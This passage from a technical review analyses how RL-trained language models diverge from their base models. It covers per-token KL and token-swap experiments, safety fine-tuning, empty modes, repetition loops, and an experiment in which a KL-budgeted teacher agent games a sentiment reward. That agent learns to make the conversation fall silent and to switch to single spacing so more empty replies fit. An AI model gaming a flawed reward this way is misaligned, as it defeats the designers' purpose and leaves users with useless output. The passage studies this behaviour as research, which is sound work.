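| 1 in 10 | 2.30 | 0.53 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.69 |

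Forcing a one-in-a-million token takes twice as much KL as forcing a one-in-a-thousand token, but the JS divergence is practically the same.

Small changes at many positions can add up to a large KL divergence. When two distributions are close, their JS divergence is about a quarter of their KL divergence. In one analysis, Meng and colleagues treat positions with a JS divergence below 0.01 as low. If 980 positions in a 1,000-token response were just under that limit, they would add about 39 nats in total, which is more than the largest KL budget in Cohen and colleagues' experiments. The true figure is probably far smaller, since the measured values cluster at zero. Still, working out what share of the nats falls at other positions requires adding up the per-token KL as well as counting the positions near zero.

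### Swapping tokens between the two models

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the few positions where the models differ are responsible for the gain in accuracy. They had the base model write a solution, but whenever the JS divergence between the two models exceeded a threshold, they sampled the next token from the trained model and let the base model continue from there. They capped the number of these substitutions per response and measured accuracy as they raised the cap. In the reverse experiment, the trained model wrote the solution and the base model supplied the tokens at the positions where the two differed.

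The table lists how many tokens had to change before accuracy roughly reached the other model's level. It excludes draws in which the other model produced the same token.

| Problems | Trained model | Who writes / who supplies tokens | Tokens changed per response | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | base / trained | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
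| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | trained / base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | base / trained | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | trained / base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | base / trained | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | trained / base | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | base / trained | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
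| AIME 2025 | DAPO | trained / base | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

Inserting about 38 tokens from the SimpleRL model into the base model's solutions raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, matching the SimpleRL model. On AIME 2025, 13 tokens were enough, and the mixture did slightly better than the SimpleRL model alone. Putting 29 base-model tokens into the SimpleRL model's AIME 2024 solutions removed the whole gain. The DAPO model had gained more from training, and adding or removing that gain took more tokens.

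Accuracy changed gradually as the cap rose. The first few swaps had a measurable effect and later ones added to it, so the gain does not depend on a single step. The base model's substitutes mostly looked reasonable, and a reader comparing two such solutions would often not notice which word had caused one of them to go wrong.

These results are much stronger evidence than the percentages alone, because the researchers changed the tokens and observed the effect. They also bear directly on the chain rule. Wherever the base model writes its own token, the mixture has exactly the base model's next-token distribution, so it adds no KL. All of the mixture's divergence falls at the positions where the trained model takes over. The experiment therefore produces a policy with the trained model's accuracy and a divergence confined to a small part of the response. (It is not a shortcut to training,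 since it needs the trained model to choose both the positions and the tokens.)

A divergence confined to a few tokens can still be large. By the formula for two outcomes, raising accuracy from 8.2% to 25.5% requires at least 0.13 nats, and raising it from 8.2% to 44.8% requires at least 0.48. Each response has dozens or hundreds of changed tokens, so the actual divergences are probably many times these minimums, but Meng and colleagues do not report the totals.

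### Whether a KL penalty causes the concentration

DAPO's changes were sparse even though it trained without a KL penalty. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that changes are sparse because the penalty limits KL, so the policy learns to diverge from the base model only where it helps.

A penalty might still make the changes even sparser. SimpleRL's changes were sparser than DAPO's, but the two models also differ in training data, in other limits on each update and in how much they improved, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. Meng and colleagues made a more controlled comparison of one of those limits, which stops rewarding a rise in a token's probability within an update once the rise passes a set percentage. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this limit at 20% and at 28%. The tighter limit left more positions with near-zero differences but made the largest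 differences larger.

Another possible explanation is that the model learns from its own samples, which is how Shenfeld and colleagues explained the low KL of their penalty-free runs. To test this, they compared four training methods on science questions. Two methods trained the model on its own answers, and two trained it on answers from elsewhere. In each pair, one method only imitated correct answers, while the other also used wrong answers as examples of what to avoid. Both methods that used the model's own answers reached the same accuracy as the other two with a much smaller KL divergence, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

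Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL over the whole distribution of answers, not token by token, so their result does not by itself explain why the changes are sparse. One plausible explanation is that a model that repeatedly imitates its own correct answers moves towards the base model conditioned on being correct. That policy differs from the base model only where a token changes the chance of success. Many tokens in a mathematical solution just copy a number or complete a phrase, so the two would differ little there.

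Confident predictions also tend to change little for a more mechanical reason. If the model gives a token a probability of 99.9%, nearly all of its samples contain that token, so training rarely has an alternative to compare it with. The adjustment for a sampled token also shrinks as its probability approaches 1. The model was already confident at most of the positions that Meng and colleagues found unchanged, though DAPO also overturned some confident predictions.

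Results from supervised training fit this account. When Meng and colleagues applied the same measurement to a version of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on example solutions, far more positions differed from the base model, and the difference stayed elevated throughout the response. Someone else's solution contains many wordings the model would not have chosen, and supervised training pushes the model towards all of them. The fine-tuned model still differed most near the start, so an early peak is not unique to reinforcement learning.

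This doesn't imply that only a few of the network's weights change. Others had reported sparse weight changes under reinforcement learning, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparsity in their own runs came from rounding in a low-precision number format. When they used a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and the model performed identically.

Changes can therefore be concentrated without a KL penalty. It is unclear how much a penalty contributes to the concentration, because none of these studies varied only the penalty and then added up the per-token KL.

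### Safety training with a different spread

If the concentration depends on what the model is trained to do, other training should be able to spread the changes out. Qi and colleagues showed this with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned it on 256 examples of refusals. Half the time the refusal came right after the request, and otherwise it came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included ordinary requests with the model's original responses, to preserve its other behaviour.

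After retraining, the per-token KL from the base model was much higher at the later tokens of harmful answers. When a response began with 5 to 40 tokens of such an answer, the original chat model went on to produce harmful content 42% to 57% of the time, and the retrained model 3% to 5%. The chat model's win rate against an older model in a general comparison of answer quality fell from 51.8% to 49.5% after retraining. Because the chat model rarely writes harmful answers itself, sequence KL could hardly show the difference in how the two chat models continue them.

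Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *SAVeR²* that, after reinforcement learning, the average per-token KL from the starting model stayed high along the response on safety data but low throughout on general data. They trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, using a small KL weight (0.001 for most models). Four scores rewarded the model for assessing the risk of a request in its reasoning, keeping harmful material out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the reasoning and answer agree, and giving useful advice.

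One would expect this if the reward depends on the whole chain of reasoning and not just on whether the response is a refusal. It resembles the example of a style rule that applies to every token. But several features of the study limit the comparison with Llama and Gemma. The starting model had already learned to reason, and it went through supervised fine-tuning on 100 examples before the reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues do not specify which model wrote the responses they used to measure KL. Also, only the longer responses contribute to the average at late positions.

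In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added up per-token KL, although not between a base model and a trained one. Like Fu and colleagues, they compared a reasoning model with a copy that had guidelines about refusing in its prompt, and they used responses that the model without the guidelines wrote. In this comparison, about 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the total KL, a concentration that measuring JS divergence could not have established.

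Much of that concentrated KL had little to do with safety. Liu and colleagues sorted the high-KL tokens by how the two models' most likely tokens differed. Some differences marked a turn towards refusal, such as "But" in place of "The", or towards considering risk, such as "check" in place of "make". Others involved punctuation, function words, topic-specific words, or different probabilities for the same word. These apparently irrelevant differences made up 71% of the high-KL tokens and 52% of their KL, though the exact shares depend on the sorting method. The word lists that Liu and colleagues used during training were much stricter, keeping 1.5% of all tokens and 7.3% of the KL.

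They then trained the model to imitate its prompted copy at those selected tokens only. Qwen3-1.7B learned from about 9 tokens per response instead of 654. Averaged over four benchmarks, it handled 89% of harmful requests safely, compared with 83% after training on every token and 54% before any training. Its reasoning scores were slightly higher as well.

In another test, Liu and colleagues trained on one group of tokens at a time. Training on tokens where the two models had the same first choice but different confidence used 115 tokens per response and brought the safety score to 79%. Training on tokens that marked a turn towards considering risk used fewer than one token per response on average and brought the score to 89%. A token's share of the KL is evidently a poor guide to how much it matters for behaviour.

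Where a model is allowed to diverge can matter as much as how far. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method that constrains each token position separately, derived from reinforcement learning with a different KL weight for each token. They made the constraint strong for the first five tokens and weak afterwards, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same kind of harmful examples that had previously removed its refusals. The model gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% of the time after constrained fine-tuning. The constrained version learned two harmless tasks nearly as well and a third, grade-school mathematics, somewhat less well, scoring 37.4% compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

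## Poor text that the base model rates as likely

Once the opening of a response has set its direction, a policy can follow the base model without adding any KL divergence, however poor the text that follows. Which poor texts a policy can reach with little divergence depends on which texts are likely under the base model, and a text can be likely in different senses. It is likely as a whole if the base model often generates exactly that text. It is likely per token if its tokens have a high probability on average. It is likely once begun if the base model, given the opening, would probably generate the rest.

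The table prices three invented responses to the same prompt by the ln(1/p) rule, with p as the base probability of the exact response.

| Response | KL if always written (nats) | Average per token | KL after the first ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, with base probability 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.9 | none |
| One particular good answer of 250 tokens | 300 | 1.2 | 288 |
| A ten-token phrase repeated until a limit of 250 tokens | 14.4 | 0.06 | 2.4 |

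In the repeated phrase, the first ten tokens together account for 12 nats, and each later token has a base probability of 0.99.

The empty response is the most likely of these as a whole and the least likely per token. The loop's total negative log-probability is about twice that of the empty response, but most of it comes from the opening, and another 250 tokens would add only 2.5 nats. A long continuation adds this little only if the base model rates it as likely given the opening.

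The good answer costs so much only because the policy recites a single wording of it.

### When the most probable response is empty

The base model's mode is its most probable response to a prompt. A reward-trained policy may settle on one response, as Dymetman's small model did. Of the responses it could settle on, the mode gives the lowest KL divergence from the base model.

The mode can be found even though the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, because adding tokens to a partial response never raises its probability. A search can therefore keep the best complete response found so far and abandon any partial response that is already less probable. Stahlberg and Byrne applied this method to translation in 2019. For 51.8% of the English sentences in one test set, their model's most probable German translation was empty.

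Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, extended the search to models with 7 billion parameters. (MAP, for maximum a posteriori, is another name for choosing the mode.)

| Model | Task | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese to English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories | completing a story | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B, pretrained only | 1,000 written instructions | 70.7% |
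| Alpaca, a LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions | the same instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco, another fine-tuned LLaMA-7B | the same instructions | 7.7% |

The larger models also had poor modes that were not empty. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's mode was the placeholder `<nooutput>`. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt. In one example from *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023), the prompt begins "We are getting a new puppy", and LLaMA's most probable response repeats the whole prompt.

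These percentages are shares of prompts, not of sampled responses. For LLaMA-7B, an empty response was more probable than any other single response on 70.7% of the prompts, but it may still be very rare. If the base model ends its response immediately once in 10,000 tries, the empty response can easily be the mode, and a policy that always gave it would still have a divergence of 9.2 nats.

### Why short and stock responses win

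A good answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, and the probability of answering well is split among them. An empty response has only one form, so all of its probability falls on a single output. Yoshida and colleagues show that a small amount of bad training data can therefore make the empty response the mode, or most likely output, even if the model learns its training distribution perfectly.

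Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and errors replace some of the training examples with one of ten equally common bad outputs. Each bad output is less common than each good translation as long as errors replace less than a third of the examples. Now suppose the task is to write the abstract of a scientific paper, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. The bad outputs become the most probable if they replace more than about 8 examples in 10³⁰. If they replaced one example in a trillion, a model that matched the training data perfectly would have a bad output as its mode, but would write a bad output only about once in a trillion samples.

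A policy that always wrote one of those ten bad outputs would have a KL divergence of 27.6 nats from the base model, compared with 69.3 for one that always recited a particular good abstract. A policy that wrote good abstracts in the base model's own proportions would have almost no divergence. A degenerate mode therefore requires little divergence only compared with other single responses. It becomes a good trade-off for a policy that has lost its variety, or when it gets a higher reward than good answers do as a group.

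The searches support this explanation. Empty modes were more common for longer inputs. The translation model did give the empty output a lower probability as inputs grew longer, but that probability fell more slowly than the probability of each good answer. If every extra word doubles the number of good answers, the probability of each one halves, and the empty output stays less likely only if its probability halves too. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA had a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single right answer. In Yoshida's thesis, Alpaca and Guanaco likewise had empty modes mostly on prompts where their sampled responses varied widely.

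The translation and story models did not have more degenerate text just below their empty modes. When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of each exact length up to 12 tokens, the results were nearly always fluent once the length allowed a complete sentence. They claim only that a bad mode does not prove a modelling error, and they do not claim that current models are perfect predictors.

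Poor text can also be likely as a category even when each example of it is unlikely. Yoshida and colleagues imagine stories of 100 words in which each word has a one in ten chance of a spelling error. The most likely single story, the mode, has no errors, since each word is more likely to be right than wrong. But only about 1 story in 38,000 is free of errors. (The paper gives this chance as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is wrong.) So even though the mode has no errors, a policy that always spelled correctly would have a KL divergence of 10.5 nats from the base model, while one that made errors as the base model does, about ten per story, would have a divergence of zero.

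### How repetition feeds itself

An empty response ends immediately, so all of its KL divergence from the base model comes from the first token. Repetitive text can run for thousands of tokens, and its KL divergence depends on how the base model's predictions change as the text repeats.

In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues showed that GPT-2 wrote dull, repetitive text when software searched for highly probable continuations instead of sampling. In 2022, Jin Xu and colleagues found that the more times a sentence has already appeared, the more likely a model is to repeat it. Text that has repeated itself three times is likely to do so a fourth time, and a model trained to predict text learns this pattern.

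Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended these measurements to eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated English and Chinese sentences up to 200 times and recorded the probability each model gave to the next token of the loop. The typical token's log-odds rose steeply over the first few repetitions and, in most models, kept rising slowly after that. After 200 repetitions they had reached 6 in Llama-3.2-3B, a probability of 99.75%, and 18 in Gemma-2-9B, where the chance of any other token was about 15 in a billion.

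The rise probably comes from how these networks copy text. Chen and Wang note that researchers usually attribute it to induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict whatever followed it. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens later, using prompts designed to cause loops. Some attention heads, the components that select which earlier text to use, became fixed on the most recent repeated stretch. When software detected this and deleted the repeated stretch from the model's stored context, the share of runs that ended in a loop fell by more than 90 percentage points. The weights stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the repeated text was sustaining the loop.

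### What it costs to hold a loop

If the base model gives each token of a loop the probability q, and a policy always writes that token, each token adds ln(1/q) to the KL divergence. The table applies this to a loop that has already started.

| Base probability of each repeated token | KL for 200 tokens (nats) | Chance that the base model stays for 200 tokens | Tokens that 10 nats would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
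| 0.5 | 139 | about 1 in 10⁶⁰ | 14 |
| 0.9 | 21 | about 1 in 1.4 billion | 95 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 13% | 995 |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 82% | 9,995 |

If the base model continues a loop with probability 0.99 at each token, it will leave the loop within 200 tokens in about 87% of runs. Its samples would show occasional repetition, usually followed by recovery. Yet a policy could stay in the loop for all 200 tokens and add 2 nats of KL divergence. Base model samples that usually recover are therefore weak evidence that a loop would add a lot of KL divergence.

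The ln(1/p) rule links the two middle columns. Chen and Wang point out that the chance of staying in a loop is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one can calculate a loop's KL divergence without waiting for one to occur, by running the repeated text through the base model once and adding up the negative logs of the token probabilities.

After 200 repetitions, the median chance of leaving the loop during the next repetition ranged from about 10% in Llama-3.2-3B to about 0.016% in Qwen3-8B. A policy that never left the loop would add about 0.1 nats of KL divergence per repetition in the first model and 0.00016 in the second. A hundred more repetitions would add over 10 nats in the first and less than 0.02 in the second. The probability of a typical token is a poor guide to these figures, because a loop can end at any token and the one with the lowest probability affects the total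 most.

Continuing a loop adds more KL divergence when the text has repeated only a few times. Chen and Wang also calculated the chance that a model given three copies of a sentence would keep repeating it until the measurement ended, usually at 200 copies. They assumed top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, here 90%. The average chance was 70% for Qwen3-8B and 0.09% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Always continuing the loop to the end would therefore add an average of at least 0.4 nats of KL divergence for the first model and at least 7 for the second. These models had all been instruction-tuned, and Chen and Wang supplied the repeated text, so the figures don't measure the KL divergence for a purely pretrained model or the amount needed to enter a loop.

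Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, separate entry from persistence. They show that the chance of a text dominated by repetition is at most

(chance of entering a loop) × (highest chance of staying for one more step)^(number of steps needed).

Taking negative logs turns this into a sum of two terms. The first is the negative log probability of entering the degenerate pattern, and the second is the negative log probability of each step that continues it, multiplied by the number of steps. When the per-step value is close to zero, nearly all of the total comes from the first term.

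Lee and colleagues also tested how much depends on the first tokens of a loop. They had an unmodified Llama model continue passages from Wikipedia, and with top-p sampling, 5.9% of the texts fell into repetition. They then went back to where each loop began, replaced two tokens with others that the model had ranked among its top two choices, and let it continue. This lowered the rate to 0.7%. When the model always wrote its most probable token, the same change reduced it from 26.6% to 10.8%. Whether the model enters a loop can thus depend on a couple of reasonable-looking tokens, much as a few ordinary-looking tokens decided the mathematics solutions in *Sparse but Critical*.

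### Why reasoning models loop

Models that write out long reasoning have more chances to repeat themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several of them on AIME problems. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperature, which makes sampling favour the most probable tokens. Small models looped more than large ones. A version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had learned to imitate the reasoning of QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. Since a perfect imitator would loop no more than its teacher, Pipis and colleagues concluded that errors in learning are a major cause of looping.

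They reproduced one such error in a small maze. A start point leads to a junction with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, a walker at the junction takes the right branch 70% of the time and returns to the start 30% of the time. The network easily learned to return but could not learn which branch was right, so it spread the 70% over all five, giving each about 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, became the most probable single choice. When the network always took its most probable step, it went back and forth between the start and the junction. In real reasoning, the easy step may be to restate a known fact, while the hard one is an idea that the model cannot tell apart from several wrong ones.

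A loop of this kind can still add a lot of KL divergence. If the network's probabilities stay the same, each round trip has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and adds 1.6 nats, so ten rounds add 16 nats and a hundred add 156. In a further experiment, Pipis and colleagues made one training example in a thousand go back and forth indefinitely. The network's first choices hardly changed, but as it kept returning to the start, the probability that it would do so again rose towards 1. In a network trained without those examples, that probability stayed roughly constant.

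An ideal predictor of the second training set would give at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to going back and forth for as long as those examples do. By the ln(1/p) rule, the whole loop would then add at most 6.9 nats of KL divergence, however many rounds it contained. A trained network only approximates this predictor, but a tiny amount of repetitive training text could still limit how much KL divergence endless repetition adds.

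Pipis and colleagues found that small errors can also cause looping. In a version of the maze where every branch should have been equally likely, the network gave some branches slightly too much probability, for example 25% instead of 20%, and they were usually the same branches on later visits. Always taking the most probable step led it to visit its most probable branch nearly 12 times on average. But at 25%, each choice of that branch adds 1.4 nats of KL divergence, so a dozen visits add about 17. A loop at low temperature can therefore add a lot of KL divergence even though each repeated step was the model's most probable choice.

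### Penalties on repetition during sampling

Software that runs language models often includes a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text. The penalty doesn't change the model itself, which still has a growing preference for the loop. Chen and Wang show that whether the penalty overcomes this preference depends on whether the penalty also grows.

Top-p sampling makes loops harder to escape. At a setting of 90%, a loop token that reaches a probability of 0.9 becomes the only candidate, so the loop has to continue. Depending on the model, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages ended up locked in this way at every token, while sampling from the full distribution locked none. A fixed penalty only raises the probability the loop token needs to become the only candidate. Subtracting 3 from the token's score, for instance, raises that threshold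 from 0.9 to 0.9945, which many loops exceed. In ten of the eleven models, a fixed penalty of 1 left at least 77% of the passages locked. A penalty that grew with every occurrence of a token left none locked by the end.

Stronger penalties can also damage good text. A popular method called DRY, for "don't repeat yourself", penalises a token more the longer the repeated passage it would extend. It lowered accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. On requests to repeat a text word for word, the success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%. DRY also missed many loops in structured text such as lists and data records, because it stops matching at line breaks, colons and quotation marks. Chen and Wang added a penalty based on how often a continuation had already occurred. Among 1,800 structured outputs, this cut the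 number containing loops from 167 to 34, and the number that looped until the length limit from 150 to none.

During training, the KL penalty per token falls as a loop continues, because the repeated tokens become more likely under the base model. By contrast, a penalty that can end a loop grows with repetition.

### Nonsense that costs a great deal

Some degenerate text gives a policy a high KL divergence from the base model. If a policy always writes the same string of 100 unrelated tokens, and the base model gives each token a probability of 1 in 10,000 at its position, the divergence is 921 nats. Kwa and colleagues found a real example, a token sequence that the Starling reward model scores highly. The KL penalty works well against text like this because every new token adds to the divergence.

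Repetition can lower the KL divergence of even strange text. If the string consists of the same ten unrelated tokens written ten times, the first copy adds 92 nats, but later copies could add much less if the base model starts copying. A reader may find both strings equally worthless, but the KL penalty would then be much smaller for the repetitive one.

### Repetition during reward training

The formula for the best penalised policy gives no general reason to expect more repetition. If a repetitive response gets a lower reward than the alternatives, that policy produces it less often than the base model does. Repetition should become more common only if repetitive responses get higher rewards, or if training fails to reach the optimum.

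Training failure seems the better explanation for the poor text in one project. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained QwQ-32B to write fast programs for graphics processors. The model revised each program over several turns, and correct programs earned a higher reward the faster they ran. After longer training, the model began producing repetitive and nonsensical text, which the researchers called junk. It appeared first in the last turn and then spread to earlier ones.

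QwQ-32B always began its reasoning with "Okay," but after about 40 training steps the trained model started to write openings such as "Okay Amigos". These openings became more frequent from around step 48, an early warning of the junk that appeared about 15 steps later. They departed from what the reference model would write, so they probably added to the KL at the start of the response.

Baronio and colleagues tried KL penalties with weights of 0.001 and 0.01, but these slowed learning and did not make training more stable. Two other changes postponed the junk until step 100: dividing the training loss by a constant instead of by each response's length, and strictly limiting the size of each update.

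This is direct evidence that a KL penalty failed to prevent repetition in training, but it covers only one project and two penalty weights, both smaller than those Ziegler and colleagues had used. It does not show that the junk had a low KL from the reference model. Baronio and colleagues do not report its KL in nats, and the nonsensical part could have had a very high KL. An unstable update may also push a policy into text that scores poorly on the penalised objective. The reference model had already had extensive post-training, so the result is weak evidence of how likely the junk would be under a purely pretrained model.

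Developers can also penalise repetition in the reward itself. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this in *MiroMind-M1* when training models to solve mathematics problems. A program looked for a repeating loop in each response and subtracted the loop's share of the tokens from the reward. A response of 10,000 tokens that started looping after the first 2,000 would lose 0.8. Training a 7-billion-parameter model was more stable with this penalty than without it.

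Li and colleagues left out the KL penalty to encourage longer reasoning. Without it the policy could drift far from its starting point, which is partly why they added the repetition penalty. Their comparison therefore does not test whether a KL penalty would have stopped the repetition. The measurements of established loops suggest that it would have done little to stop one already under way. Suppose the last 8,000 tokens of that response were a 20-token sentence repeated 400 times. At the rate Chen and Wang measured in Qwen3-8B after 200 repetitions, those tokens would add about 0.06 nats of KL divergence, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 would subtract 0.006 from the reward.

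## An experiment in which a trained teacher falls silent

Neither of those projects reported how many nats of KL divergence the repetitive text added. Cohen and colleagues, however, ran an experiment for their paper at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in which they gave an agent a KL budget for a whole conversation and a reward it could exploit by staying silent. They then looked at which tokens used up the budget.

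### The conversation and its reward

The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, writes the student's lines. The experimenters also measured the teacher's KL divergence from this model. Every conversation starts from the same short transcript. The agent writes until it begins a new line with "Student:", and Mixtral then writes until it begins a new line with "Teacher:". Either speaker can therefore stay silent by immediately writing the other's label.

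Each time the student finishes a line, a small classifier called DistilBERT rates how positive the line is, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that rating as its reward. The conversation stops when the transcript reaches 256 tokens. The agent aims to maximize its total reward, and late rewards count as much as early ones.

Cohen and colleagues deliberately chose an imperfect reward. Among the conversations Mixtral would ordinarily write, a teacher with happy students is plausibly a better teacher. But nobody would want a teacher to pursue cheerful replies regardless of the consequences.

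An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, half the score of the happiest possible reply, but it uses hardly any of the 256 tokens. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and a silent one, with just the two labels and some line breaks, takes 10. Then 240 tokens have room for 6 ordinary exchanges, which score at most 6 in total, or 24 silent ones, which score 12. If leaving out blank lines cut the silent exchange to 8 tokens, 30 would fit and score 15. These lengths are invented, but silent exchanges always score more in total if each takes less than half as many tokens as a delighted one.

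The student's sampling temperature probably made silence easier to sustain. The experimenters set it to 0.05, which greatly magnifies differences between Mixtral's token probabilities. If Mixtral gives one token 1.5 times the probability of another, the student samples the first about 3,300 times as often. Once an empty line becomes Mixtral's most likely continuation, the student will leave its line empty nearly every time. The KL divergence is computed only on the teacher's tokens, so the student's silence doesn't count against the budget.

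### Replacing the penalty with a budget

A rough calculation suggests why Cohen and colleagues found no fixed penalty that worked. Suppose silence raises the reward for a conversation by 10 and requires 20 nats. The penalty deters silence only if its weight, β, is above 0.5. But at β = 0.5, a happier wording that adds 0.1 to the reward for one reply is worthwhile only if it requires less than 0.2 nats. Early in training, an agent will mostly find small improvements like this one, and a penalty strong enough to rule out silence leaves little to gain from them.

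An adjustable penalty might not have solved the problem either. Lambert traces the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to an adaptive version of PPO (proximal policy optimization), the training method in the teacher experiment. That controller can raise β by at most 2% per update, so it would need 35 updates to double it. An agent that suddenly found a high-reward strategy could stay far above the KL target for some time.

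The experimenters instead built the limit into the policy. They froze Mixtral's weights and trained a single layer on top. This layer takes as input the activations of Mixtral's last three hidden layers and the fraction of the conversation remaining, and it adjusts the score of each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. One extra output sets the share of the remaining budget to use on the next token.

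Write b for Mixtral's next-token distribution and a for the adjusted one. The software searches for the number α between 0 and 1 at which the mixture

αa + (1 − α)b

has exactly the chosen KL divergence from b. If even a itself is too close to b, the software uses a. It then draws a token and subtracts that token's log ratio from the budget. A token that the agent has made less probable than it was under Mixtral gives a little of the budget back.

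Training lasted 6 million steps. Over the first half, the experimenters gradually raised the budget from zero to its final value, which was 20 nats in three runs and 10 nats in four.

### What the trained teachers wrote

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to bring about a conversation in which neither side said anything. It also switched from double to single spacing, so that more empty replies would fit into the 256 tokens. This switch also added KL divergence mostly at the start, because Mixtral tended to continue the new layout once a few turns had followed it.

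A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to make the change of spacing or to leave every reply empty. It still used almost the whole budget to move towards silence, and it succeeded part of the time. This is roughly what the formula for two outcomes predicts. If lasting silence required 15 nats, for example, a policy with an average divergence of 10 nats could reach it in about 70% of conversations.

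The printed transcripts are not a careful sample. Cohen and colleagues say they printed the first ones they looked at, though they might have replaced any that were especially unusual. They also measured how much KL divergence empty replies contributed across many conversations, and found that the first few accounted for a large fraction of the total.

The policy's design may explain some of this early use of the budget. Before training, the extra output was set to use one sixteenth of the remaining budget on each token. A policy that kept this setting and met its targets would use 64% of its budget on the teacher's first 16 tokens and 92% on the first 40, whatever it was writing. Training could change the setting, and the reward also gives the policy a reason to use the budget early, because a conversation that falls silent sooner collects more empty replies. Separating the two causes would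 require runs with a different initial setting.

But the default cannot explain why the silence lasted. An agent with little KL budget left has to stay close to Mixtral's next-token distribution. If the teacher stays silent under that restriction, Mixtral itself must assign that silence a high probability. Using up the budget early, whatever the cause, therefore strengthens this part of the evidence.

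The budget also limits how unlikely the silence can have been. By the ln(1/p) rule, any behaviour that a 20-nat agent shows in every conversation must have a probability of at least 1 in 485 million under the base model. If the teacher is silent for 30 turns of a conversation, the geometric mean of Mixtral's probability of silence on those turns must be at least 51%, even if the agent used its whole budget on them. The first few silent turns used a large fraction of the budget, so the probability on later turns must have been higher still.

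The teacher's silence stayed within a small, enforced limit on KL divergence, and it was also likely under the base model once it had begun. These are separate findings, though they are easy to confuse. The experiment does not show that the silence would have persisted under an ordinary KL penalty at a weight that developers use, because the experimenters never got such a penalty to work.

### The comparison of teachers

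To check that the trained teachers were worse, Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of transcripts. For each pair, it chose which teacher was better and which behaved in a more complex or unpredictable way. The table shows how often it chose the teacher named first, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
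| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

Agents with more KL divergence from the base model taught worse and more simply. The 10-nat agent did nearly as badly against the base model as the 20-nat agent, even though it was silent less consistently. The 10-nat agent lost less often on complexity, presumably because its conversations still contained some words.

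The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was already an old model when the paper came out, and a judge that simply preferred fuller transcripts would give much the same answers. Its weakness matters less than usual here, because few people would prefer a teacher who says nothing when the student says "I didn't want to bother you". The exact percentages are less trustworthy than their direction, and they don't measure how much worse the losing teacher was.

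The intervals are also narrower than the real uncertainty. Their width corresponds to about 300 pairs per comparison, so they account for chance in which transcripts the judge saw, but not for variation between training runs, of which there were few. The experimenters discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it had learned to collect much less reward than the others, which left three agents at each budget.

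Discarding the failed run is reasonable when studying what a well-optimized policy does with 10 nats, but that run should be counted when estimating how often training leads to silence. One failure in four also suggests that the training was somewhat unreliable, even with the budget built in.

All of the runs used one base model and one reward, which gave an empty reply 0.5. If an empty reply had scored zero, the agent could not have earned a high reward by staying silent, though it might have found another way, such as repeating a short exchange of pleasantries to the end. The base model could also matter a great deal. Chen and Wang's models differed widely in how well they sustained a loop, so silence might be much easier or much harder to sustain with a model other than Mixtral.

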